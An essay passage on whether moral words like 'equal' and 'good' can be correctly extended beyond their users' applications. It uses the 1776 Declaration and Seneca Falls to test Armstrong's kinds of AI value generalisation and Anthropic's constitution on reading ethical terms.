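The American Declaration of Independence stated in 1776 that all men are created equal. Almost no American women could vote at the time, and married women generally couldn't hold property in their own names. In 1848 a convention at Seneca Falls, New York, adopted a declaration that "all men and women are created equal". The US Constitution has protected women's right to vote since 1920.

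This was an extension to a neglected case rather than a new one. Everyone in 1776 had met women and knew that they were human. The question had also come up that spring, when Abigail Adams asked her husband John, who later signed the Declaration, to "remember the ladies" in the new country's laws. He wrote back that he could not but laugh. The word "men" in the Declaration could mean either human beings or males, but looking the word up could not have settled who should vote.

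Most people now think the women at Seneca Falls were correcting a mistake. Boyd can explain this by saying that both generations were talking about the same thing and that the later one understood it better, partly because it had lived under a limited democracy. Sayre-McCord can say that moral theory had improved. The correction is harder to explain if a word means only what its users apply it to, because then the women would only have changed the word's meaning.

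Suppose someone in 1776 had used each of Armstrong's three kinds of generalisation to train a system on examples of who counted as an equal. Naive generalisation would have left women out, because the examples did. Guided generalisation would probably have left them out too, because the system's overseers would have corrected any suggestion to include them. Explicit generalisation might have correctly included women decades early, but John Adams would have seen that as a malfunction.

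Armstrong told a commenter that people could test, and to some extent prove, that a system generalises human values at least as well as any human would. It isn't clear how they would do this when people disagree, because a system that agreed with Abigail would have failed a test written by John Adams.

### How one developer asks its model to read moral words

Anthropic faced a version of this problem when it wrote a constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026. It explained that it uses words such as "good" and "ethical" to mean whatever they normally mean, with whatever status the correct theory of ethics gives them. It left open whether they refer to something definite, such as a natural kind or a consensus among people, or whether ordinary moral talk is more confused than that.

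This instruction resembles Putnam's advice about lemons, which is to record what sort of word "lemon" is and let facts about the world determine the rest. It doesn't define "good" by the present list of good things, so a model that follows it can accept that people are now making mistakes like those of 1776. But it helps only as far as the normal meaning of "good" settles the matter. If Horgan and Timmons are right about Putnam and Nozick, careful speakers of the same language can apply the same moral word by different standards, and the instruction doesn't specify which standard to use.

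Armstrong thinks an AI agent can avoid such disputes in most of its work. It mainly needs the ethics of its role, such as not defrauding or deceiving anyone, obeying the law, serving its owner and asking when unsure. People who disagree about moral theory mostly agree on these. He imagines an agent whose owner has it polish emails that are really meant for fraud. As it learns more about the world, it realises that real people are receiving them and losing money, and it stops. But if a recipient were an uploaded mind, the agent could not work out from the rule against defrauding people whether that recipient counted as a person.
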